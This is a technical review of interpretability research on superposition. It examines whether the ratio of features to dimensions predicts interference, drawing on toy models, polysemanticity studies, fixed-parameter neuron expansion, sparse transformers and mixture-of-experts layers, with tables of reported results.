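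A negative γ pushes every direction towards length 1, and the count of represented features depends only on length, so a high count is expected. The lower loss is better evidence that the extra features were useful. For equally frequent features, the formula from Guo and colleagues puts the critical width at only about 7 here, so networks 10 to 100 wide should represent every feature if nothing penalizes their weights. A positive γ does penalize them. Each extra feature adds about 1 to the sum of squared weights, while the benefit of representing it is proportional to its frequency, so a strong enough penalty removes the rarest features first. The ratio d/m does not account for this penalty.

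### When overlap helps

Correlations between features can make overlap useful. Elhage and colleagues found a rough pattern in how toy models represent correlated features as room shrinks. With enough room, the features get orthogonal directions. With less, their directions move close together, so each feature raises the estimate of the other. With even less, the network merges them and represents only their principal component. Anticorrelated features tend to get directions with negative overlap.

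Two features in one dimension can show the benefit of correlation. Suppose both have mean zero, variance one and correlation ρ, and the network gives both the weight 1/√2. The readout of each feature is then (f₁ + f₂)/2, where the other feature's term is cross-talk. Its mean squared error is (1 − ρ)/2, so R² is (1 + ρ)/2. R² is 0.5 for uncorrelated features, 0.95 at a correlation of 0.9, and 1 for features that always have the same value. The ratio is 2 and the overlap is 1/2 in every case.

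Prieto and colleagues derive the general version for autoencoders without a ReLU. The best such network projects the features onto the m directions along which they vary most. The cross-talk in the readout of feature i is then

(1 − |wᵢ|²)fᵢ − εᵢ

where εᵢ is the reconstruction error. If the features vary along no more than m directions, εᵢ is zero, and the cross-talk supplies exactly the part of the signal that the feature's own short direction leaves out. Otherwise, the total error is the variance that lies outside the m largest principal components.

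For features of equal variance, the best average R² of a linear readout is therefore the share of the total variance in the m largest principal components. If the features are uncorrelated, this share is m/d, so the ratio alone determines the best R². Correlation raises the share without changing d or m, so predicting the best R² also requires knowing how the variance is distributed across components.

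Weight decay favors this solution because its squared weights add up to m, compared with about d when a network recovers every feature separately. Prieto and colleagues tested this on the word lists from Wikipedia, using 10,000 words and 1.6 million blocks of 20 lines each. In a network of width 200, the directions for words on related topics formed clusters. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 but returned when the researchers added weight decay. The evidence for the clusters comes from visual inspection of two-dimensional maps of the directions.

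Individual words provide a more direct test of whether overlap helps. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but the word's R² on real text was above 0.5. In 81% of the held-out samples that contained "Beatles", the estimate was better than for the word alone. Correlated words supplied most of the evidence, and a negative bias and the ReLU prevented false positives when those words appeared without "Beatles".

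The same overlap improves the network's estimates when an input follows the correlations in the training data and makes them worse when it doesn't. For example, when "Christmas" appeared without the words that usually accompany it, the network estimated it at only about 0.2 instead of 1.

A second test is less convincing. A linear decoder recovered the twelve months with an R² of 0.98, although no two month directions were orthogonal. This shows that a linear readout is enough, but not that overlap helped, because an unconstrained linear readout can separate any linearly independent directions, however much they overlap.

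Features in one layer can also differ from each other, so a single d/m for the layer can't describe them all. In a network 800 wide, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the chosen standard, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder. In a separate comparison, as network width increased, the directions for the months became nearly orthogonal, while those for the first ten Roman numerals were still overlapping and ordered.

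A network can cluster features without representing them well. Even words with an R² below 0.3 formed meaningful clusters. The network placed each of these words near related ones but preserved little of what distinguished it from them.

Overlap can also speed up training. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) analyzes an idealized case in which all n features of a cluster have the same direction. The weight for that direction approaches its final value at a rate proportional to n times the cluster's total variance. For ten features of equal variance, this is 100 times the rate for one feature. But no readout can then tell the ten features apart, so learning their shared direction faster doesn't show that the network recovers them better.

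### Structural and incidental interference

If some overlap reflects real relations in the data, it is useful to distinguish it from overlap that only saves space. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call interference incidental when unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, share dimensions because they rarely occur together. They call it structural when the shared dimensions reflect a relation, such as the cyclic order of the days of the week.

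The method uses the m × m matrix F = WWᵀ. This matrix has one eigenspace for each distinct eigenvalue, and the eigenspaces are at right angles to one another. For each feature, the method computes the share of the feature's squared length that lies in each eigenspace. Two features that lie entirely in different eigenspaces have no overlap.

For example, suppose a three-dimensional layer represents "rock", "paper" and "scissors" as a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" as an opposite pair along the remaining axis. F has the eigenvalue 3/2 on the plane and 2 on the axis, which are the numbers of features per dimension in the two groups. For unit directions arranged like this, a feature's squared overlaps with all the others add up to its group's eigenvalue minus 1, which is 1/2 in the triangle and 1 in the pair. The ratio within each group therefore predicts this sum exactly, while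 the ratio for the whole layer, 5/3, gives the wrong sum for both groups.

Ivanov and colleagues prove that toy models split into such groups whenever the capacities of all features add up to exactly m. They then trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 features, two for each combination of 32 widths from 16 to 512 and 50 levels of sparsity. Total capacity was close to m throughout, with slight deviations for very sparse features. The theorem is therefore a good approximation for these networks, but applying it requires the trained weights, because d and m alone are not enough to predict which features will share a group.

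The experiments do not test the distinction between structural and incidental interference, because the synthetic features had no meaningful relations to one another. The spectrum of F also can't show which kind is present, since F depends only on the weights. Three unrelated features that never occur together could form the same triangle as "rock", "paper" and "scissors", with the same eigenvalues. Telling the two cases apart requires data on when the features are active and how the network uses them.

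Some geometric structure isn't interference. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add integers modulo 113, with a 100-dimensional vector for each integer. The integers outnumber the dimensions, and their vectors form circles. But the network computes with a few sine and cosine values for each integer. When the researchers kept only the dimensions for these values, fewer than a tenth of the total, accuracy was still 94%. Removing only those dimensions reduced it to 3%. The ratio of features to dimensions is 1.13 if the integers are counted as features, and below 0.1 if the sine and cosine values are.

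### Polysemantic neurons with width to spare

Features can also come to share neurons by chance during training, even when the layer has plenty of neurons. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity. Ivanov and colleagues use "incidental" differently, to refer to features that rarely occur together.

Their research note *Incidental polysemanticity* describes an autoencoder with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, so d/m is between 1 and 1/16. Exactly one feature is active on each input. Training adds an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the activations. Polysemantic neurons arise as follows:

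1. The starting weights are random, so each feature begins with a slightly stronger connection to one neuron than to the rest.
2. Reconstruction makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all of a feature's weights at the same constant rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until each feature usually has a single neuron.
3. Two given features start with the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. There are about d²/2 pairs, so about d²/(2m) pairs collide.
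4. In half of the collisions, the two weights have the same sign. Each feature then triggers the readout of the other, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron.
5. In the other half, the signs are opposite. The cross-talk is negative, the ReLU turns it into zero, and nothing separates the features.

The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about d²/(4m), or 64 at a width of 256 and 4 at a width of 4,096. The trained networks followed this trend, with a factor close to 1/4. By this formula, the expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 neurons, 64 times the number of features.

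The two features on a shared neuron have exactly opposite directions, so their overlap is −1 and each produces full-strength cross-talk in the other's readout. The error is zero only because the ReLU removes the cross-talk and the features never occur together. This is more than the neuron-basis mixing in a rotated layer, where neurons respond to several features but the feature directions are still orthogonal.

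The L1 penalty determines the form of the overlap. Lecomte explains that it was strong enough to align the feature directions completely with individual neurons. Without it, rotating all the directions would not change the loss, so asking what a single neuron represents would mean little. Features could still overlap without the penalty, because perfect reconstruction of these inputs requires only that every direction has length 1 and that no two directions have a positive inner product.

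A commenter on the note objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if each feature were active independently. The researchers agreed that this assumption mattered but thought it fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely occur together. They had not tested other rates of co-occurrence. If features were independent, an opposite pair sharing one neuron would have the same small error as in the one-dimensional example, and giving each feature its own neuron would remove that error. Separate neurons are therefore always better when the layer has spare width, but for rare features the gain may be too small for training to separate them quickly.

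In this case, the ratio leaves out the course of training, beginning with the random starting weights. The note suggests a remedy that would leave most of the network unchanged, which is to duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training. The hope is that each copy would take over one feature, but the researchers had not yet tried it.

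### Weighting the numerator by co-activation

A defender of the ratio could reply that d is simply the wrong numerator, and that features should count for more or less depending on how often they are active together. The error formula for linear readouts in the survey by Shi and colleagues offers some support. For features with mean zero, unit-length directions and a tied readout, the mean squared error on feature i is

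Σⱼ Σₗ (wᵢ · wⱼ)(wᵢ · wₗ) Cov(fⱼ, fₗ)

where j and l run over all the other features. Statistics on how features vary together are therefore necessary for predicting cross-talk.

The error depends on the signs of the overlaps as well as on their sizes and the features' co-activation. Suppose feature i overlaps two others by the same amount a, and those two have variance one and a correlation of 0.9. Then the error is 3.8a². If one overlap is −a instead and nothing else changes, the contributions mostly cancel and the error is 0.2a², nineteen times smaller.

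It is also unclear whether frequent co-activation should raise or lower the numerator. If two features have opposite directions, inputs that activate both cause errors, so co-activation should raise it. But co-activation of "December" and "Christmas" should not raise the numerator, because the overlap between these features improves reconstruction.

Correlation and co-activation can matter for different outcomes. Two independent features that are each active on half of all inputs occur together on a quarter of them, with a correlation of zero. Two features active on the same 1% of inputs have a correlation of 1 but occur together only 1% of the time. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) concludes that polysemanticity in sparse autoencoders depends on how often features occur together, not on their correlation. Correlation is the important quantity for constructive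 overlap in a network's own layers, so a single weight per pair of features can't represent both statistics.

A more promising numerator is an effective count of the directions along which the features vary, such as the participation ratio of their covariance. This count falls when features are correlated, as it should, but it can still be a poor predictor of the error. Suppose one set of features varies equally along ten directions, while a second has 31.6% of its variance along one direction and the rest spread evenly over 10,000 others. Both sets have a participation ratio of about 10. A layer ten dimensions wide can reconstruct the first set perfectly with a linear readout but loses about 68% of the variance of the second.

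Using all the correlations would avoid this problem, but the predictor would no longer be a ratio. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the positions of feature directions contain important structure that superposition alone doesn't explain. A commenter replied that specifying every correlation between features would already supply the answer, because the full set is nearly equivalent to the feature directions themselves. The 10,000 words in the experiments by Prieto and colleagues have about 50 million pairwise correlations, while a network 800 wide has only 8 million weights in W.

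No numerator based only on the data can account for the effects of weight decay or random starting weights. Liu and colleagues changed the weight decay γ while drawing inputs from the same distribution, and the collisions that Lecomte and colleagues describe can change from one random start to the next. In both cases, any number computed from the features' statistics and the layer's width stays the same. Replacing the numerator d with r, the number of features the network represents, would capture most of the effect of weight decay. But r comes from the trained weights, so researchers can't use it to predict before training how a layer will share its dimensions among features.

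## Adding neurons without adding parameters

Widening a layer lowers the ratio of features to neurons, but it normally also adds weights, so a wider network may do better simply because it has more parameters. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* separates these effects by adding neurons while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. "Interference" here can mean overlap, which the paper estimates from the weights, or damage, which it measures as lost accuracy.

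### How the expansion works

The method, called fixed-parameter expansion, starts from a classifier with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons:

1. Train an ordinary dense network, in which every neuron connects to every input.
2. Replace each neuron with α sub-neurons and divide its inputs among them, so that each input weight goes to exactly one sub-neuron.
3. Give every sub-neuron a copy of the original neuron's bias and output weights.
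4. The copies add output weights, so set the smallest weights in the network to zero until the original number remains.
5. Continue training without reviving the zeroed weights. For comparison, train the dense network for the same extra time.

The split changes what the network computes. Suppose two groups of inputs contribute 2 and −1 to a neuron with no bias. The dense neuron outputs 1. If each group goes to its own sub-neuron, the ReLU turns the −1 into zero, and the outputs add up to 2. The extra training lets the network adjust to this change.

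With α = 2, the expansion halves the number of features per neuron, but it also halves the number of inputs per neuron, so an improvement could come from either change.

### A task with known features

In the main test, the network receives a list of true-or-false variables and decides whether they satisfy a formula. The formula consists of clauses, each with four variables of its own, and is satisfied if all four variables in at least one clause are true. The clauses are the features, so the researchers know how many there are and which inputs belong to each. Half of the examples satisfy the formula, so guessing is 50% accurate.

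In a case study with eight clauses, the researchers compared a random division of the inputs with one that kept each clause's variables together:

| Network | Neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8 | 78.7% |
| Split at random | 16 | 88.7% |
| Split by clause | 16 | 99.4% |

Pruning had little effect here. Doubling the neurons adds only eight output weights, so step 4 removes eight of 272.

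The random split is the fairer test of the effect of neuron count. Splitting by clause builds in information about which variables belong together, which the dense network had to learn. The random split adds no such information and still removed almost half of the errors.

The researchers then varied the numbers of neurons and clauses. With eight clauses, the relative gain shrank as the dense network got wider. With eight neurons, the gain rose with the number of clauses up to about 16, then leveled off or fell. They suggest that beyond this point even the expanded network is too crowded to separate the clauses. Adler and Shavit prove that computing q features can require on the order of q log q parameters, however many neurons there are, so some limit is inevitable, but their bound doesn't determine where the plateau should occur.

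The pattern changed when the researchers added a trainable linear layer before the classifier. With eight neurons, random splitting then raised accuracy by 4.3 to 7.4 percentage points. The gain showed no clear trend as the number of clauses rose from four to 32, an eightfold increase in clauses per neuron.

### Capacity, similarity and accuracy

Splitting also raised total feature capacity. With eight neurons and eight clauses, the total was 3.9 in the dense networks, 7.0 after splitting by clause and 6.8 after random splitting. No feature's capacity can exceed 1, so the maximum total was 8 in every case, and the increase reflects less overlap. With 32 clauses, the dense total was already close to its limit of 8. It rose to 16.9 with clause splitting and 13.8 with random splitting, which was possible only because the expanded networks had more neurons.

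*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* fits straight lines to results from networks of different widths and reports that accuracy gains correlate closely with increases in capacity and decreases in the cosine similarity between neurons. But accuracy and capacity both increase most in narrow networks, so the fits don't show that one causes the other.

Capacity tracks accuracy less well in other comparisons. With eight original neurons, clause splitting multiplied total capacity by 1.9 at 15 clauses and by about 2.2 at 20 or more, although the accuracy gains stopped growing around 16. With eight clauses, the two kinds of split produced almost the same capacity, but splitting by clause was consistently more accurate.

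The evidence from cosine similarity is weaker still, because splitting automatically lowers the similarity. With eight neurons and eight clauses, the average similarity between neurons' input weights fell from 0.29 to 0.15 with clause splitting and to 0.17 with random splitting. Sub-neurons from different original neurons share only about 1/α² of the inputs, and each keeps about 1/α of its original neuron's squared weight length, so their average similarity is about 1/α of the original value. Sub-neurons from the same neuron have a similarity of zero. With α = 2, splitting alone would reduce 0.29 to about 0.14 before any further training.

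Similarity between neurons also differs from overlap between features, because similarity is measured between rows of the weight matrix and overlap between columns. For example, when a layer of two neurons represents five features whose directions form a regular pentagon, the neurons' weight vectors are orthogonal even though every pair of features overlaps.

A more direct test traced which input connections the network used when each clause was satisfied. Networks split by clause generally had a smaller share of connections serving several clauses, though not every configuration showed a large difference.

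### Counting collisions

The paper also gives a theoretical argument that even random splits should help. It defines a collision as one neuron connecting to all the variables of two different clauses, in which case training may push that neuron's weights in conflicting directions. In a dense layer with m neurons and d clauses, every neuron has a collision for every pair of clauses, so there are m × d(d − 1)/2 collisions. With eight neurons and eight clauses, the total is 8 × 28 = 224.

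After the expansion, each sub-neuron connects to a random 1/α of the inputs. If a clause has c variables, the probability that a sub-neuron connects to all 2c variables of a given pair of clauses is about 1/α^(2c). There are α times as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about α^(2c − 1). For α = 2 and c = 4, that factor is 128, which leaves an expected 1.75 collisions. The exact expected number is lower, about 0.55, because the approximation is inaccurate for only 32 inputs.

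Random splitting can also spread a clause's variables across different sub-neurons. In this example, a sub-neuron has about a 5% chance of connecting to all four variables of a given clause. If the 16 sub-neurons choose their inputs independently, there is a 44% chance that none connects to all four, so on average about 3.5 of the eight clauses lack such a sub-neuron. The paper's bound requires about 41 original neurons for a 95% chance that every clause has one.

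The random-split network reached 88.7% with eight original neurons, and its weights for many clauses were spread over several sub-neurons. It probably combined partial evidence from them. The argument doesn't account for this because it assumes that a single neuron must receive all of a clause's inputs to compute it.

The predicted reduction in collisions also comes entirely from giving each neuron fewer connections. Adding eight more dense neurons would halve the features per neuron but double the collisions, from 224 to 448. The argument therefore supports sparser connections more than it supports the ratio as a predictor of interference.

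### Image classification

In the image experiments, the features are unknown. The researchers trained small classifiers on FashionMNIST pixels and on outputs from CLIP, a pretrained image model. The table compares dense networks with randomly split ones, using the number of neurons before expansion:

| Images | Narrowest network | Accuracy, dense and split | Widest network | Accuracy, dense and split |
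|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 3 neurons | 63.5%, 79.8% | 10 neurons | 85.2%, 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 neurons | 32.7%, 51.3% | 128 neurons | 79.2%, 79.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | 3 neurons | 38.5%, 60.3% | 16 neurons | 88.6%, 89.2% |
| ImageNet-1k, five layers | 6 neurons per layer | 13.0%, 13.9% | 16 neurons per layer | 46.9%, 47.0% |

The gains were largest in narrow networks, as the hypothesis predicts. The researchers also tried clustering the inputs by the dense network's weights to keep related inputs together, but this worked no better than a random split.

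Some of the largest gains are hard to interpret. When the researchers trained an image network together with its classifier, several narrow dense versions stayed at 1% accuracy, which is chance for 100 classes. Random splitting raised the accuracy of one of these, with eight neurons, to 14.9%, but the dense version had failed to train, possibly for reasons other than interference.

To vary the demand for features, the researchers changed the number of CIFAR-100 classes. Random splitting changed accuracy by the following numbers of percentage points:

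| Original neurons | 40 classes | 60 classes | 80 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 3.29 | 4.31 | 5.90 |
| 15 | 0.65 | 2.31 | 1.83 | 2.53 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 1.27 | 1.47 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

The gain rises almost steadily with the number of classes per neuron, from 0.15 points at 1.6 to 5.90 points at ten. This is the paper's best evidence from images that the ratio predicts how much adding neurons helps. The prediction is only approximate, since the gains at exactly four classes per neuron range from 0.82 to 2.31 points.

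But the gains follow the dense network's accuracy about as closely, with splitting helping more when the dense network did worse. The share of errors that splitting removed also rose, from about 1% to 16%, so having more errors to correct doesn't fully explain the larger gains. Still, adding classes can make a task harder for reasons other than crowding. The number of classes is also only a rough proxy for the number of features, because one class may need many features and several classes may share a feature.

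### Controls and other explanations

An important control has as many neurons and non-zero weights as the expanded network, but each sub-neuron chooses its inputs at random, so sub-neurons from the same neuron can share inputs. The results on CIFAR-100 were:

| Original neurons | Dense | Overlapping inputs | Disjoint inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
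| 16 | 69.7% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| 64 | 78.6% | 78.1% | 78.8% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.1% | 79.4% |

The researchers conclude that disjoint inputs are essential and that adding neurons is not enough. This fits the results for networks with 32 or more neurons, where the control did slightly worse than the dense network. But in the narrower networks, where splitting helped most, the control kept all of the gain at four neurons, 88% at eight and about two thirds at 16.

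Collisions don't explain the advantage of disjoint inputs either. The expected number of collisions depends on how many inputs each sub-neuron has, not on whether sub-neurons share inputs. A simpler explanation may be that the control loses useful weights. Selecting each sub-neuron's inputs independently omits about a quarter of the original neuron's trained input weights at α = 2 and nearly a third at α = 4, while duplicating others.

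Regularization, which limits a network's ability to memorize its training data, is unlikely to explain why sparse connections help. The researchers tested this explanation with DropConnect, which switches off a new random set of weights at each training step and uses all the weights, scaled down, at test time. Networks trained with DropConnect did worse than the dense network at every width. Expansion also helped most in the smallest networks, which are the least able to memorize. However, the DropConnect comparison tests only one form of regularization.

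No one appears to have published an independent replication of the method, but an older experiment found a similar effect. In *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020) used fixed random sparsity from the start of training. They widened the first layer of an ImageNet classifier from 64 to 181 channels while keeping the network at 11.7 million weights, and accuracy rose from 68.0% to 70.7%. A dense network of the same width, with 90.7 million weights, reached 70.9%.

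Golubeva and colleagues explain the effect using kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two inputs. Under certain conditions, an infinitely wide network behaves like a simpler model that depends only on a kernel. They propose that a sparse network does best when its kernel before training is close to the infinite-width one. Widening the network while keeping the number of weights fixed brings the kernels closer, until the connections become too sparse. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, the kernels were closest at about the width where accuracy peaked. For a network that starts with eight neurons and 784 inputs, their approximation puts the best width at about 160 neurons, each with 5% of the possible connections. This prediction doesn't depend on the number of features in the data.

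They also found that widening a network with no nonlinearity raised its accuracy from about 90% to 92.7%. They argue that the greater expressive power of a wider ReLU network therefore can't be the only reason widening helps. But the original network had five neurons for ten digits, so widening it also removed a bottleneck. This result is compatible with crowding as an explanation.

A larger network may also help by allowing a limited number of weights to be placed more effectively. In a further experiment, *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* replaced the expanded network's weakest connections with random new ones during training. This improved accuracy by 4.5% with four original neurons and 0.5% with 16. The new connections could give the same input to several sub-neurons of one original neuron, so the benefit did not require strictly disjoint inputs.

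### Sparse transformers

The expansion experiments did not include transformers. The closest evidence comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code with most weights set to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. When they made a model larger but kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, it predicted code better and became easier to interpret.

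Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by counting the connections in the smallest part of the network that can perform a simple task, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. A smaller circuit suggests that the network's tasks are less entangled, but its size doesn't measure overlap or cross-talk. They also note that a larger model has more places to put the same number of weights, so it can compute more functions. Reduced crowding is therefore only one possible reason for the improvement.

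*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found interpretable descriptions for up to 20–30% of the non-zero weights with a large effect on the model's predictions, compared with 0–3% in dense models. This comparison shows a benefit of sparse weights but doesn't isolate the effect of neuron count.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which a layer of 8,192 neurons was compressed into a dense layer of 1,024 to study how polysemantic neurons arise. The smaller layer reproduced the original's outputs with a normalized squared error of 0.078. This close match doesn't by itself show that the neurons became more polysemantic. The compression also removed a limit on how many neurons could be active at once, so the two layers differed in more than width.

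Fixed-parameter expansion still runs every neuron on every input. Shi and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't directly test Elhage and colleagues' prediction that mixtures of experts should have less superposition.

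## Networks that route inputs to experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router picks A of the E experts for each input. In a language model, an input to the layer is a vector representing one token, which is a word or part of a word. The layer works as follows:

1. The router multiplies the vector by a matrix, which gives each expert a score.
2. The A experts with the highest scores run, and each receives the whole vector.
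3. The router converts the scores into weights, which usually add up to 1 over the selected experts.
4. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by its weight and adds the results.

Training often includes a load-balancing penalty, which discourages the router from sending nearly everything to a few favorite experts.

### Total, active and usage-weighted width

The capacity of a layer that routes inputs to experts could be its total width or the width it uses on each input, and the right choice is not obvious. Suppose a layer has ten experts of width 2 and runs two of them on each input. Its total width is 20, but only 4 dimensions can carry information about any one input. With 100 features, the ratio is 5 features per dimension using the total width and 25 using the width per input.

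Weighting each expert's width by how often it runs seems like a compromise, but the simplest version changes nothing. Every input uses exactly two experts, so the average width in use is 4 however unevenly the router distributes the inputs. An effective count of experts does depend on the distribution. Suppose two popular experts each run on 80% of inputs and the other eight on 5% each. Their shares of all the work are then 0.4, 0.4 and eight times 0.025, which gives:

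| Measure of width | All experts equally popular | Two popular experts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 20 | 20 |
| Active per input | 4 | 4 |
| Effective, from the entropy of the shares | 20 | 8.7 |
| Effective, from their participation ratio | 20 | 6.2 |

Some layers of a network can use their experts more evenly than others. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained small language models with eight layers of 1,024 experts, each a single neuron. Only 3 of the 8,192 experts were never used. The Gini coefficient of usage, which is 0 when all experts are used equally and close to 1 when a few account for nearly all usage, was 0.56 in the first layer and 0.29 in the last. For comparison, the coefficient would be 0.56 if 44% of a layer's experts were used equally and the rest never, and 0.29 if 71% were. The usage-weighted width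 may therefore be considerably larger in the last layer, although the total and active widths are the same.

A router can use all experts equally without separating different inputs. If each of ten experts received a tenth of the medical text and a tenth of the code, the usage-weighted width would be at its maximum, but each expert would still need features for both. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) found in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that language models reading a prompt can use identical experts in their deeper layers for texts from unrelated domains.

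Active width could also vary from input to input. Gülmez designed DynaMoE to run more experts on more complex inputs. But for each input, it selects the experts whose scores exceed a fixed percentile of all the experts' scores for that input, so it selects the same number every time unless scores are tied.

### Separate inside the experts, together in the output

Suppose one expert represents "diode" and another represents "poet". Each expert has its own neurons, so the two features cannot overlap inside the layer. If we join the activations of all the experts into one long list, no coordinate is nonzero in both feature directions, so their inner product is zero.

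This separation is limited because the router sends whole inputs to experts, not individual features. If a text about a poet mentions a diode and only one expert runs, that expert must either represent both features, which may then interfere, or lose one of them. Running both experts preserves both features, but the layer then adds the two outputs, so the features may still interfere.

In a transformer, the weighted sum of the experts' outputs goes into the residual stream, a shared vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Suppose two experts write unit vectors with an inner product of 0.5, and the router gives each a weight of 1/2. Projecting the sum onto the first vector gives 0.5 from the first expert and 0.25 from the second, so a third of the result is cross-talk, even though the features never shared a neuron.

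Experts in real models do not use separate parts of this vector. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) compared the separation between experts with the variation within them in 18 layers of six models and found them about equal, with a median ratio of 0.97. This is inconsistent with each expert having its own set of directions. Experts can also overlap more in their input directions than in their output directions. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) measured more overlap between experts in OLMoE than in ZAYA1-8B for input directions, but less for output directions.

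Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, tested what happens when experts can't write to the same place. Each of their layers has 768 experts, one for each coordinate of the residual stream, and runs 38 of them per token. Every expert reads the whole vector but writes only to its own coordinate. They trained two runs each of this design, a standard mixture and a dense model, with nearly equal computation per token:

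| Model | Total parameters | Loss | Readability of output coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Experts with separate outputs | 274.2 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 363.7 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |

To measure readability, a language model described each coordinate from passages that strongly activated it. The score is higher when this description fits new passages for that coordinate better than another coordinate's description does. The standard mixture had the least readable outputs, so routing alone did not keep concepts separate once the experts' outputs were added. However, orthogonal features that are rotated away from the coordinates would also score badly, so low readability does not prove overlap. The standard mixture also had the lowest loss, so it predicted text best despite any overlap in its outputs.

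### Toy mixtures of experts

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* tests crowding inside experts most directly, using an adaptation of the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Each expert compresses the features and reconstructs them with its own weights and a ReLU, and the network adds the reconstructions of the selected experts. The first comparison was between a dense network of width 6 and a network with three experts of width 2 that ran one expert per input. It used 20 features, each active on 10% of inputs and each 30% less important than the one before.

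| | Dense | Three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Total width | 6 | 6 |
| Active width | 6 | 2 |
| Features represented | 10 | 8 |
| Features per dimension of total width | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Features per dimension of active width | 1.67 | 4 |

The mixture has a lower ratio of features to width than the dense network when counting total width, but a higher ratio when counting only active width. Neither ratio describes an individual expert, because no expert represents all eight features. Any two features could overlap in the dense network, whereas in the mixture features overlapped only within the same expert, which happened in at least one expert.

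To measure packing within experts, the paper averages the Frobenius ratio (squared weights per dimension) over them:

features per dimension = (1/A) Σₑ pₑ ‖Wₑ‖² / mₑ

Here Wₑ is the weight matrix of expert e and mₑ is its width. The paper describes pₑ both as the probability that expert e runs and as the expert's average weight after selection. These are not equivalent when more than one expert runs, because the probabilities add up to A and the weights add up to 1. The formula gives a proper weighted average of the packing in the experts if pₑ is the probability, but that average divided by A if pₑ is the weight.

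This ambiguity affects the main experiment, which compared four networks with 100 equally important features and a total width of 20 at many levels of sparsity:

| Network | Width of each expert | Experts running | Active width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | – | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The dense network had the most features per dimension. The mixtures' values stayed near 1 and fell as the number of experts rose. Both definitions of pₑ agree for the network with four experts, where A is 1, so comparing that network with the dense one is sound. The trend among the mixtures is less certain. For the network with 20 experts, a value of 1 would mean one feature per dimension by the first definition but five by the second. Dividing by 1, 2 and 5 would produce a downward trend even if the packing were the same in every mixture.

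Even if every expert had a true packing of 1, the layer might not represent 20 different features, because several experts can represent the same one. The dense network's reconstruction loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower at every level of sparsity, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The paper attributes this advantage to the dense network's greater superposition. This agrees with the weight-decay experiments of Liu and colleagues, in which networks with more overlap also had lower loss.

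Another set of experiments kept the active width fixed and added experts, so the total width grew. The networks ran one expert at a time and had either two features and one dimension per expert, or three features and one or two dimensions per expert. With more experts, the sharp phase changes of the dense versions became more gradual. One expert usually specialized in the most important feature. Between sparsities of roughly 0.5 and 0.7, outcomes varied irregularly in some mixtures, which suggests that several solutions had similar losses.

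In these experiments, adding experts lowered the average loss, so mixtures did better than dense networks of the same active width. They still did worse than dense networks of the same total width. At least in these toy models, a mixture's useful capacity lies between those of the two dense networks.

Experts can fail to separate features even when the network has enough total width to give each feature its own dimension. In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 such networks, each with 100 features and ten experts of width 10. With ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly, that is, without substantial overlap. The average expert represented only 0.7 features cleanly, although it had ten dimensions.

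The routing statistics may explain this. An expert with exactly one clean feature ran on 67% of inputs where that feature was the only one active, but on only 18% of all inputs containing it. On the other inputs containing it, other features determined which expert ran, and that expert had to represent the feature or lose it. Each expert therefore had to handle many more features than its one-tenth share.

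### Neurons inside language-model experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested whether routing also makes neurons easier to interpret in large language models. They compared six mixtures with six dense models, matched where possible by the number of parameters active per token. The test covered 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX notation and elements of computer code. For each concept, the method had four steps:

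1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept.
2. For each expert, keep only the tokens that the router sends to it.
3. Choose the neurons whose average activation differs most between examples and non-examples, and train a linear probe on between one and 64 of them.
4. Report the score of the best expert and layer, or of the best layer in a dense model.

The score was F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of examples detected, and is 1 for a perfect probe. In the mixtures, a single neuron often scored nearly as well as 64, while single neurons in dense models scored much worse. Mixtures that ran a smaller fraction of their experts also tended to score higher. Herbst and colleagues conclude that expert neurons are closer to representing one concept each.

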